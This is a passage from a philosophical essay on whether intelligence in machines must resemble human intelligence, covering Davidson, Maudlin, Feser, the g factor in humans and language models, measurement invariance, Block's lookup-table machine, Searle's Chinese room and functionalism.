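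Psychologists have objected that people are often irrational. In one experiment, participants see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked to turn over only the cards needed to check that any card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The right choice is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that psychologists can identify this mistake only by assuming that the participants are reasonable in most other ways, for example in how they respond to the task. Davidson's view requires people to be largely rational, which allows for many mistakes.

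The philosopher Stephen Stich supports an objection that matters more for AI by asking us to imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy inferences hard. Ludwig doubts that this makes sense, because having a concept involves recognising the simplest inferences that depend on it. The theorem-prover that cannot follow a rope through a drawing is not such a case, since tracing a line is not an inference about theorems. But if it proved deep results about prime numbers and regularly denied that seven was prime, we would have to wonder whether its proofs were about prime numbers at all. Davidson's argument is therefore a reason to take some strange failures more seriously than others.

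Davidson's standard is human-centred only because the interpreters are human. An alien interpreting us would have to start from its own beliefs. There might be thinkers too unlike us to interpret, though on his view we could never have good grounds for saying we had found one. LLMs are much easier to interpret than such thinkers, because they learned from human writing and mostly agree with us about rabbits and drawers.

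Correspondence is a greater problem for machines. *Davidson on turing* reports that Davidson rejected Turing's test on the grounds that having concepts requires certain causal connections with objects, which Turing's machine lacks. The article calls this reasoning fallacious, though it accepts that *some* concepts involve a causal connection. To think about rabbits, a system may need some connection with them, perhaps through people who have seen rabbits. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for prime numbers, so Davidson's argument seems weaker against a theorem-prover than against a chatbot that discusses rabbits.

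### What a system's origin tells us

Tim Maudlin relies less on what we can say about machines than on what we can infer about them. His argument, in the Daily Nous discussion of the *Nature* comment, has roughly these steps:

1. We first understand intelligence in terms of what we ourselves do in certain cases.
2. We call others intelligent when the best explanation of their behaviour is that they are doing something appropriately similar.
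3. Anyone making such an inference should use all the available information, including that a human speaker grew up and usually went to school, whereas a present-day computer did neither.
4. The same behaviour can therefore be good evidence of intelligence in a human and poor evidence of it in a present-day computer.

Maudlin applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a good answer is better evidence if we know the person had no phone. This is a strong reply to the charge of bias, because an examiner who asks whether a candidate could have looked up the answers is being careful, not biased.

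Wittgenstein would have questioned the first step. He imagines that everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle", but nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, so their contents cannot explain how people share the word. Similarly, if I knew what intelligence was only from my own case, I would know only what *I* call intelligence.

Maudlin could answer that we learn the word "intelligence" from public examples, such as a child solving a puzzle, and use it for whatever in people produces such performances. In the same way, people used "water" for whatever filled the rivers before anyone knew its chemistry. This answer would fit his remark that we do not understand how we do it, because neurobiology is so hard. But it would mean that we don't yet know which similarities between people and machines are the appropriate ones.

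Even if every step is right, the argument establishes only that human origin is evidence of intelligence, not that intelligence requires human likeness. Wittgenstein draws a similar distinction between symptoms and criteria. A falling barometer is a symptom of rain but is not part of what we mean by "rain".

Maudlin's comparison with fruit makes this difference easy to miss. His shopper wants to know whether an apple grew on a tree, which is a question about origin, so learning that a factory made the apple settles it. If the shopper wanted to know whether the apple was nourishing, learning about the factory would only be a reason to test it more carefully. Maudlin would readily credit an evolved silicon alien with intelligence, so he can't think that intelligence requires a human origin. In this respect, intelligence must be more like being nourishing than like having grown on a tree.

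How much origin matters also depends on what else could explain the behaviour. Suppose a student who understands the subject is fifty times more likely to answer a question correctly than one who does not. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the student understands by fifty. If the student saw the answers the night before, a correct answer is about equally likely either way, so the odds barely change. A new question makes the test informative again. Similarly, an LLM's training on human writing is another possible explanation for its fluent small talk. It is a much weaker explanation for a proof that nobody had written down before, though a sceptic could still say that the system recombined familiar steps.

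In the same discussion, a commenter asked Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from us could perform so well that he would count it as intelligent. He answered no, again citing his look-up table. But even if something unintelligent could produce a piece of behaviour, that doesn't make it probable that it did. Signatures are usually good evidence of who signed, even though a forger could copy almost any of them.

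### Is only the mind a black box?

Vannacci draws a stronger conclusion from how engineers make LLMs. He thinks that text prediction already explains what LLMs do, whereas we have no such alternative to intelligence for explaining human behaviour. He therefore objects that Chen and colleagues treat minds and LLMs as comparable black boxes and judge both by their outputs. He concludes that to show an AI system had general intelligence, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

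No machine could meet this condition if it is taken literally, since some mechanism always accounts for what a machine does. The condition could also rule out human intelligence, yet people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained how the brain produces speech.

We can also know how engineers trained a system without knowing why it gave a particular answer. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5008. Anyone who reads the code can see why its output means that 5009 is prime. We can seldom find such a reason in the connections of a neural network, and Cappelen and Dever point out that human brains are obscure in the same way.

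Vannacci grants that an LLM's complexity makes its steps difficult to retrace. His argument is more plausible as a claim about which explanations we need. If we could explain every step of an LLM's proof without mentioning what the system was trying to prove, calling the system intelligent would add nothing to the explanation. That would be a good reason to doubt that it is intelligent, but we can't show that such an explanation is possible just by describing how the system learned.

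### Whose cognitive work is it?

Comparing a machine with a person may be a mistake if people are doing part of the machine's work. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI as a relationship in which technology appears to do some human cognitive labour. The definition is deliberately broad and covers even the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" who woke workers. People can also have different relationships with the same device. A calculator does no harm to an adult who already knows arithmetic, but it can prevent a child from learning to add.

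On this view, all AI is human-centred, whether or not it resembles a human. Guest argues that LLMs conceal the labour of programmers, of poorly paid workers who refine their output, and of everyone whose writing went into the training data. Guest compares them to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a person hidden in its cabinet. Guest also objects to studying LLMs with psychological experiments, because researchers who do so assume from the start that the systems have a psychological standing comparable to that of living organisms.

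The person hidden inside the Mechanical Turk deserved the credit for its chess. Anyone assessing an AI system should therefore find out how much people contributed to its answers, including while it was running. But if an LLM proves a theorem that none of those people could prove, the proof can't be credited to a hidden mathematician. Human mathematicians also depend on teachers and textbooks, and we still call them intelligent.

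Something can also have a relationship with human labour and still have abilities of its own. A tailor does work that his customers would otherwise have to do, and he is still skilled. In an experiment, a researcher can give an LLM a puzzle without assuming that it has a psychology, but she does assume something like that if she interprets its score exactly as she would interpret a person's.

### A strict definition that mentions no humans

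A concept can exclude all current machines without being modelled narrowly on people. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. An alien could have all these abilities, whatever its body was made of and even if it cared about nothing that humans care about.

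Feser criticises Chen and colleagues for defining intelligence by what it enables people to do, such as mathematics and science. He thinks this is like defining gold as a yellow metal, which doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. He agrees with them that intelligence can look different in other beings, but he thinks they need criteria for when something is too different from us to count as intelligent. Without such criteria, someone could call a stone intelligent and say that its intelligence need not resemble ours. This is a reasonable demand, and critics of human-centred concepts have to meet it as well.

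His definition doesn't rule out intelligent machines by itself. To rule them out, he relies on the further claim that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that conjurors use sleight of hand, so we know that they are only simulating magic, however impressive the show. Unlike Maudlin, he therefore denies that we need to look for the best explanation of what AI does.

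The comparison assumes what Feser has to prove. Sleight of hand cannot be real magic because nobody would call an effect magic if ordinary means produced it. But Feser defines intelligence as a list of abilities, which leaves open whether physical processes could produce them. Neurons too respond to the physical properties of signals. Feser could reply that human understanding involves more than neurons, but he would then be relying on a theory of the human mind rather than on what "intelligence" means.

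### From birds to aircraft

Suppose someone has seen only birds, bats and insects fly. They are all alive and all flap their wings, so she might think that both are part of flying. Then she sees a glider, which is not alive and does not flap, but stays up and travels where the pilot steers it. This is probably what she wanted to know about when she asked whether some animal could fly, so she could extend the word "fly" to the glider. She would not extend it to a falling stone, which also moves through the air. She has separated what made her examples cases of flight from what they merely had in common.

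But this doesn't prove that we should extend "intelligent" to machines in the same way. Anybody can see an aeroplane leave the ground, and the same physics explains how wings hold up both aeroplanes and birds. We have no equally settled account of what makes human behaviour intelligent. Usage is also a poor guide. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and calling it swimming would not change how a submarine moves.

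Sometimes a familiar concept doesn't determine what to say about a new case. Wittgenstein's example is "It's 5 o'clock on the sun". Explaining that this means the same time there as when it is five o'clock here doesn't help, because we don't know what would count as the same time on the sun. Saying that an intelligent machine does "the same as we do" is just as unhelpful until someone specifies what would count as the same.

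### Removing what is accidentally human

Cappelen and Dever propose a way to extend human-based theories of meaning to machines. They complain that philosophers have built accidental features of human communication into these theories. Their method, *anthropocentric abstraction*, starts with a theory that works for humans, removes those accidental features and keeps the general pattern. The theory must keep enough detail to avoid being empty, but not so much that it excludes machines for no good reason. They call this level of abstraction the "sweet spot".

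They apply this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names get their meaning. Parents give a baby a name, other people learn it from them, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. Someone at the far end of this chain can talk about Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist. To find out whom the speaker means, we have to look at the history of the name as well as the speaker's mind.

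Cappelen and Dever then imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that tells a bank that Lucie, who wants a mortgage, is a high-risk borrower. Kripke's account doesn't seem to fit, because SmartCredit never points at anything and has no intention of using words as other people do. But pointing and intending may be just the human way of connecting a word with the world. In SmartCredit's case, training can make the connection:

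1. Programmers label many past borrowers as high or low risk.
2. SmartCredit estimates how likely each borrower is to be high risk.
3. A scoring rule penalises estimates that disagree with the labels.
4. SmartCredit adjusts its connections to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats.

After enough rounds, its output is about high risk because high risk is what the programmers trained it to detect.

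The details of training affect what the output means. Suppose the programmers wrongly label three borrowers as high risk. SmartCredit might then have learned to detect either high risk or the odd property of being either high risk or one of those three people. The rule used to score its predictions can matter too. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a probability *p* of being high risk. In Cappelen and Dever's example, one rule sets the penalty at 2(1 − *p*)² and another sets it at −log *p*, using logarithms to base 10. If *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first penalty rises by less than 2% (from 1.960 to 1.996), but the second rises by 50% (from 2 to 3). The second rule therefore discourages extreme errors more strongly, so versions of SmartCredit trained with different rules could end up detecting slightly different properties.

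Cappelen and Dever choose between such interpretations by asking which would give *us* the most knowledge, since they think gaining knowledge is a central purpose of interpreting AI. Their theory therefore still depends on human interests, even after they have removed the accidental human features. This need not be a bias, because a bank has good reason to care about what it can learn from SmartCredit's output.

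We could try the same method on intelligence, although Cappelen and Dever do not. Suppose a child learns to open one kind of latch and then works out how to open another. We might set aside the details of hands, latches and childhood and keep the ability to use what one has learned on a new problem. If we kept only the ability to respond to a signal, an alarm clock would count as intelligent. People will disagree about where to stop. Maudlin would keep some similarity in how the task is done, and Feser would keep the grasp of abstract concepts. Each would have to explain what that feature contributes to intelligence in humans, because showing that humans have it isn't enough.

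## Does the science of human intelligence apply to machines?

Psychologists have tested people's intelligence for more than a century, and the scores predict academic success, job performance and how long people live, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. But because psychologists developed these tests on people, the tests may not separate what matters in human intelligence from what is merely human. A test that works well for people may measure something else in a machine, or nothing at all.

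### Where the g factor comes from

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold* and measure it with correlations, which are 0 if two sets of scores have no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 if they do so perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

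Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores have these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman thought that a single unobserved variable might lie behind all such correlations. Factor analysis, the method Sternberg's team applied to ratings of behaviour, gives each test a *loading*, which here is its correlation with that unobserved variable. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. So we can multiply vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with pattern puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two tests, which leaves the square of vocabulary's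 loading:

(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. As a check, 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35, which is the correlation between arithmetic and digit memory in the table.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of people's scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. Psychologists call this factor the *g factor*, or *g*, and in real human data it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

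Real correlations never fit a single factor this neatly. If pattern puzzles and digit memory correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, g would leave part of that correlation unexplained, and researchers might add another factor for whatever those two tests share. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with seven such narrower factors, which he called "primary mental abilities". Later psychologists combined the two views in the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, a hierarchy with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it and many narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (such as vocabulary), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. One reason to separate fluid reasoning from knowledge is that fluid reasoning tends to decline with age while knowledge grows. Dan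 Hendrycks and colleagues have since based a definition of AGI on this hierarchy.

### What g leaves open

The g factor describes differences among people. If everyone had the same score on every test, there would be no correlations and no g, however clever everyone was. So an ability that almost everybody has, such as recognising a cup from an unusual angle, contributes hardly anything to g. It is also not a level of ability. People who all do badly can still show a positive manifold if those who do slightly better on one test also tend to do slightly better on the others. "General intelligence" in this sense is quite different from what most people mean by artificial general intelligence.

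The g factor doesn't identify a mechanism either. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would explain the correlations. Spearman believed in such a capacity and compared it to mental energy. Others have suggested that it is the brain's speed or efficiency.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that doesn't require such a capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent and equally important skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary draws on 64 and arithmetic on 49, they will share about 31 on average, and their scores will correlate at about 31 / √(64 × 49), or roughly 0.56. If pattern puzzles draw on 36 skills and digit memory on 25, we can expect all the correlations in the table above, even though this imaginary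 mind has no general ability.

Another explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities help one another to develop. A child who reads a lot learns new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. We cannot tell from a factor analysis of the table which of these explanations is right. So we could not conclude that a machine worked like a human mind because its scores had the same pattern as human scores, or that it lacked some special human capacity because they had a different one.

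### When does a score mean the same thing?

To compare a machine's score with a person's, we need reason to think that the test measures the same ability in both. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*, and *Position* (2025) argues that comparisons between groups are not valid without it. A simple way to make it precise is to suppose that, apart from chance, a person's score depends on ability as follows:

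score = *a* + *b* × ability

Here *a* is the score of someone with zero ability, and *b* is how much the score rises for each unit of ability. Suppose *a* is 20 and *b* is 10 for people, so a person with an ability of 3 scores 50. If LLMs have seen some of the questions in training, *a* might be 40 for them, and an LLM with an ability of 1 would also score 50. We could still use the test to compare LLMs with one another, because *b* is the same for all of them, but it would overstate their ability relative to people's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats differences between humans' and LLMs' average scores as uninterpretable until researchers have shown that both *a* and *b* match.

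*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists check for invariance even when they move a test from one group of people to another. Invariance can fail badly when LLMs take personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three LLMs answered a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. This doesn't prove that ability tests fail in the same way, but it means we can't assume invariance.

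In an older example, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that took 12 intelligence quotient (IQ) tests, on which the average human score is set at 100. The program used keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, for example, it could check whether the numbers rose by a constant amount. It averaged 96.27, with scores on individual tests ranging from 59 to 112.5.

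Sanghi and Dowe scored the program generously. They reformatted most of the questions before entering them, and the program could not attempt many common types, including questions about pictures, directions and comparisons. For each question it could not attempt, they gave it the average mark for guessing, which is a quarter of a mark if there are four options. But most of its success came from answering a few types of question very reliably.

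Suppose Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more blocks. A person with an IQ of 96 could at least try to work out how far Joe is from where he started, but the program could not begin to. The score therefore supports predictions about the person that it doesn't support about the program. This example illustrates what goes wrong without invariance, but it isn't a statistical test of invariance, because a single program is not enough to estimate *a* and *b*.

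The program was an undergraduate project. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that it was meant to show that IQ tests are unsuitable for machines, not that the program was intelligent. They were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to let experts write a new set of intelligence tests for computers. In the harder version of his challenge, a computer would have to pass without methods tailored to the tests.

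Detterman's proposal would have excluded a program built around familiar question types. Psychologists already adapt tests for children and disabled people, and might reasonably do the same for machines, but Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, ask what would guide the adaptation. If the experts simply chose questions that current machines fail, the test would resemble the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Such a test distinguishes people from machines, but people need hardly any intelligence to pass it.

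The g loadings of questions in people can't guide the choice of questions for machines either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that continuing a series has a high g loading in people, yet their simple program did it well. They also point out that a programmer could make a machine that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Calling a question "easy" assumes a population of test-takers, and they think machines are too varied to form one.

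### The g factor in language models

LLMs have since provided something closer to a population. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed those too similar to others, which left 591. They analysed the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure.

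Later analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The table compares their results with those of Ilić and Gignac and of Krakauer. Krakauer's and Zhu's figures are for the first principal component, which is closely related to the first factor.

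| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

These percentages are all higher than the 40% to 50% typical of people, but that doesn't show that LLMs have more general intelligence than we do. Ilić and Gignac suggest other explanations. LLMs don't get tired, so researchers can give them very long tests, which contain less random error to weaken the correlations. The tests were also mostly verbal and fairly similar to one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly takes its strong first factor as a sign that many popular tests measure much the same thing.

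Test scores may also correlate because newer models are better at almost everything. If an analysis includes models from 2020 and 2025, their scores will correlate even if the tests have nothing in common except that newer models do better on them. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, which lowered the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this fall is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no fall at all. A strong general factor remained in both analyses, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the correlations.

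An LLM's size may also help explain the positive manifold. Size is usually given as the number of parameters, which are mainly the strengths of the model's connections. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 tests and found that the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance they shared. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between the tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the positive manifold, but far from all.

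Kearns also built a model that included size and let ability affect test scores along a curve instead of a straight line. In this model, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared mainly because of the curve. This weakens the case that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size.

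Size may not be a rival explanation to general intelligence. If larger brains made some people better at every test, we would call brain size a cause of their general intelligence. Likewise, more parameters might give an LLM a more general ability. Shared training data is a more serious rival. Most LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer points out that their developers also try to improve their scores on well-known tests. A company that trained its model on more textbooks and practised on more of the tests could raise all the model's scores together without making it better at new kinds of problems. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has already learned to do.

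The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which calls the analogy between LLMs and people who take tests "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", found eight factors in data from 60 models and 44 tests. Zhu's own data supported only one factor by the usual rule. But when Zhu used the models' other scores to predict their results on four tests of economically useful work, a single overall index explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small and depended on the method of prediction, but it suggests that a single index omits some useful information.

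None of these studies shows that LLMs have the *human* g factor. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but that structure did not fit. They found a general factor and one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading. They admit that their tests of fluid reasoning were not very good, so the poor fit is weak evidence of a difference between LLMs and people. A better test would give the same questions to many people and many LLMs and compare the values of *a* and *b*.

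Factor analysis can also miss a weakness that all the models share. Suppose every LLM fails the rope puzzle. The scores would all be zero and could not correlate with anything, so the puzzle would not affect the general factor, and we could find a very strong g in a population of systems that cannot follow a rope. Researchers may not even include such a puzzle. Zhu left the only test with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. A strong g factor among LLMs therefore means that the better models tend to be better at many of the tests researchers chose, but it does not show that any of them has broad ability.

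### Is intelligence a natural kind?

Scientists can learn a lot about gold from a single sample, because other samples have the same melting point and react with the same chemicals. Philosophers call gold a *natural kind*, meaning a grouping that supports reliable scientific inference. Jade is different because the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different compositions. A geologist who studied only jadeite could easily be wrong about a piece of nephrite.

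Human intelligence has some of the marks of a natural kind. Krakauer reports that g factors from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95, and g also predicts how people do at work and school. Similarly, Zhu could predict an LLM's results on one test fairly well from its results on others. But an inference that works for people may fail for machines. We would expect a person who proves new theorems to be able to follow a rope through a drawing, but the imagined theorem-prover cannot. On present evidence, intelligence may be less like gold than like jade, which is two different minerals. There are useful regularities among people and among LLMs, but no guarantee that the same ones hold for both.

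In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal ones. His evidence included cases where brain damage destroyed one ability and spared another, and people with a single exceptional talent. If he is right, there may be no single answer to whether the theorem-prover is intelligent, just as there is no single answer to what jade is made of. The positive manifold is a problem for his theory, because people who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial ones. But abilities can be correlated and still distinct, as height and weight are, and Gardner could add that written tests hardly measure musical or interpersonal ability.

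Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its tools, culture and other agents, rather than to the agent alone. They compare this combination to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. They conclude that intelligence is specific to tasks and contexts and that we cannot measure all agents on a common scale.

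This fits the program that passed IQ tests, since part of its success was due to the people who retyped the questions. It also fits current LLMs, many of which can run code and search the web. Krakauer thinks testing such a model without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

But the argument doesn't rule out that something belongs to the agent. One battery can light a bulb more brightly than another in the same circuit, and one student can learn more than another from the same book. If a person's test scores predict how well she will do in several different jobs, she must be bringing something from one context to another. We can still compare a machine with a person, but Barack and Jaegle give us a good reason to specify the context when we do.

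### Does the history of the concept discredit it?

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that the concept of intelligence is value-laden because people have long used it to justify power over others. Men claimed to be more rational than women, and colonisers more intelligent than the people they ruled. Francis Galton, a pioneer of mental testing, also founded eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children. Cave thinks this history still affects debates about AI. For example, people used to the idea that the more intelligent should rule the less intelligent may readily assume that a superintelligent machine would try to dominate us.

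A bad history doesn't make a measurement inaccurate. If IQ scores predict exam results, they do so whatever Galton wanted to use them for. Cave's history counts more strongly against inferring a person's worth, or right to rule, from a test score, an inference that no correlation between tests could support.

A test's history can still affect its validity if its makers' values influenced what they put in it. Psychologists can check for this by testing for measurement invariance between groups, or by checking whether scores predict equally well for each group. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* gives an example of such an influence. Early intelligence testing developed in schools and cultures that valued written answers to prearranged questions, and this preference has affected how people think about AI. Written tests probably also make LLMs look more intelligent than tests with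 more physical tasks, such as following ropes, would.

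## Must an intelligent machine work the way humans do?

Two systems can give the same answers by completely different methods. If the method matters to intelligence, we need to know whether intelligence requires human methods or only rules out methods that are too crude for any intelligent being. The philosopher Ned Block drew attention to this difference with an imaginary machine.

### A machine that looks up its replies

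Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, opposes the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. His machine can hold a typed conversation for an hour, and it works like this:

1. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
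2. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

Block describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type. Yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Maudlin's look-up table is a machine of the same kind.

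Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible hour-long conversation. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores only one reply to each remark, but if the interrogator types half of the sentences, even this machine needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

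Block replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. That is fair, but there are too many possible conversations for a real machine to store. Any real system that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It might still be doing something unimpressive. Block suggests that a much smaller table, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, could do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening.

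He also argues that we already consider how people produce their performances. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability at chess.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that the table is obviously stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by storing results instead of recalculating them, and automatic rules could in principle do this until only a table was left, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott concludes that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too.

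This is a good reply to the claim that the programmers did all the thinking. But storing results can also remove the process that made them impressive. A multiplication table printed by a calculator contains all the right answers but cannot multiply. *Behaviorism and psychologism* criticises Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

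If Block is right, behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is intelligent. It doesn't follow that an intelligent system must work like a human. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and only later discover that their minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they were never intelligent. The lookup table isn't intelligent because its processing is too poor, not because it is unlike ours. Block admits he cannot say exactly what the table lacks, but he suspects it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

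### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, about understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself shut in a room with an English rulebook for answering Chinese messages. He cannot read Chinese, but he follows the book's rules for which characters to send out in reply to those that come in, and people outside take him for a native speaker. He argues that he would understand none of the Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would understand no more than he does.

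Block's objection applies to one absurdly simple kind of program, but Searle's applies to every program, because he could in principle follow any program's rules by hand. Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese, just as a brain does although no single neuron understands anything. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

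Even if Searle is right in this argument, he hasn't shown that only humans can understand. He thinks a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and he leaves it to science to find out whether other materials could have them. He compares this to asking whether photosynthesis requires chlorophyll.

### Chauvinism and liberalism

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the same mental state can probably take many physical forms, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. Some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a particular activity of neurons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were one kind of brain state, all these animals would have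 to share it, despite their very different nervous systems.

This suggests that we should define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, a view called *functionalism*. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts five cents | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
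| Someone inserts ten cents | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and five cents change, goes to state 1 |

Any device that follows this table has the two states, whether it uses gears or electronic circuits. Functionalists think beliefs and pains are states of this sort in a much more complicated system.

Block argues that functionalists face a dilemma over how much of the human system another system must share to have a mind. If they require the detailed organisation that psychologists find in humans, they exclude the Martians. He calls this *chauvinism*, which means denying mental states to systems that have them. If they require only the rough organisation that people know about through common sense, they include systems that have no mind, which he calls *liberalism*. One of his examples of such a system is a hollow robot whose head contains a crowd of little men, each pressing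 a button when a particular light comes on. If all that matters is the pattern of inputs, states and outputs, a rich eccentric might give the economy of Bolivia a mind by arranging its finances to match the pattern of his own mind.

The examples are more convincing about experience than about intelligence. It is very hard to believe that Bolivia's economy could be in pain. But if its workings perfectly matched those of a human mind, someone could put a chess problem to it as a series of payments and read a good solution from its accounts. Many people would still refuse to call the economy intelligent, but they would need a better reason than the fact that it is an economy.

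Block's two errors resemble anthropocentric bias and anthropomorphism, but they aren't the same. A theory is chauvinist if it wrongly excludes a mind, even if the people who hold it have good reasons and so aren't biased.

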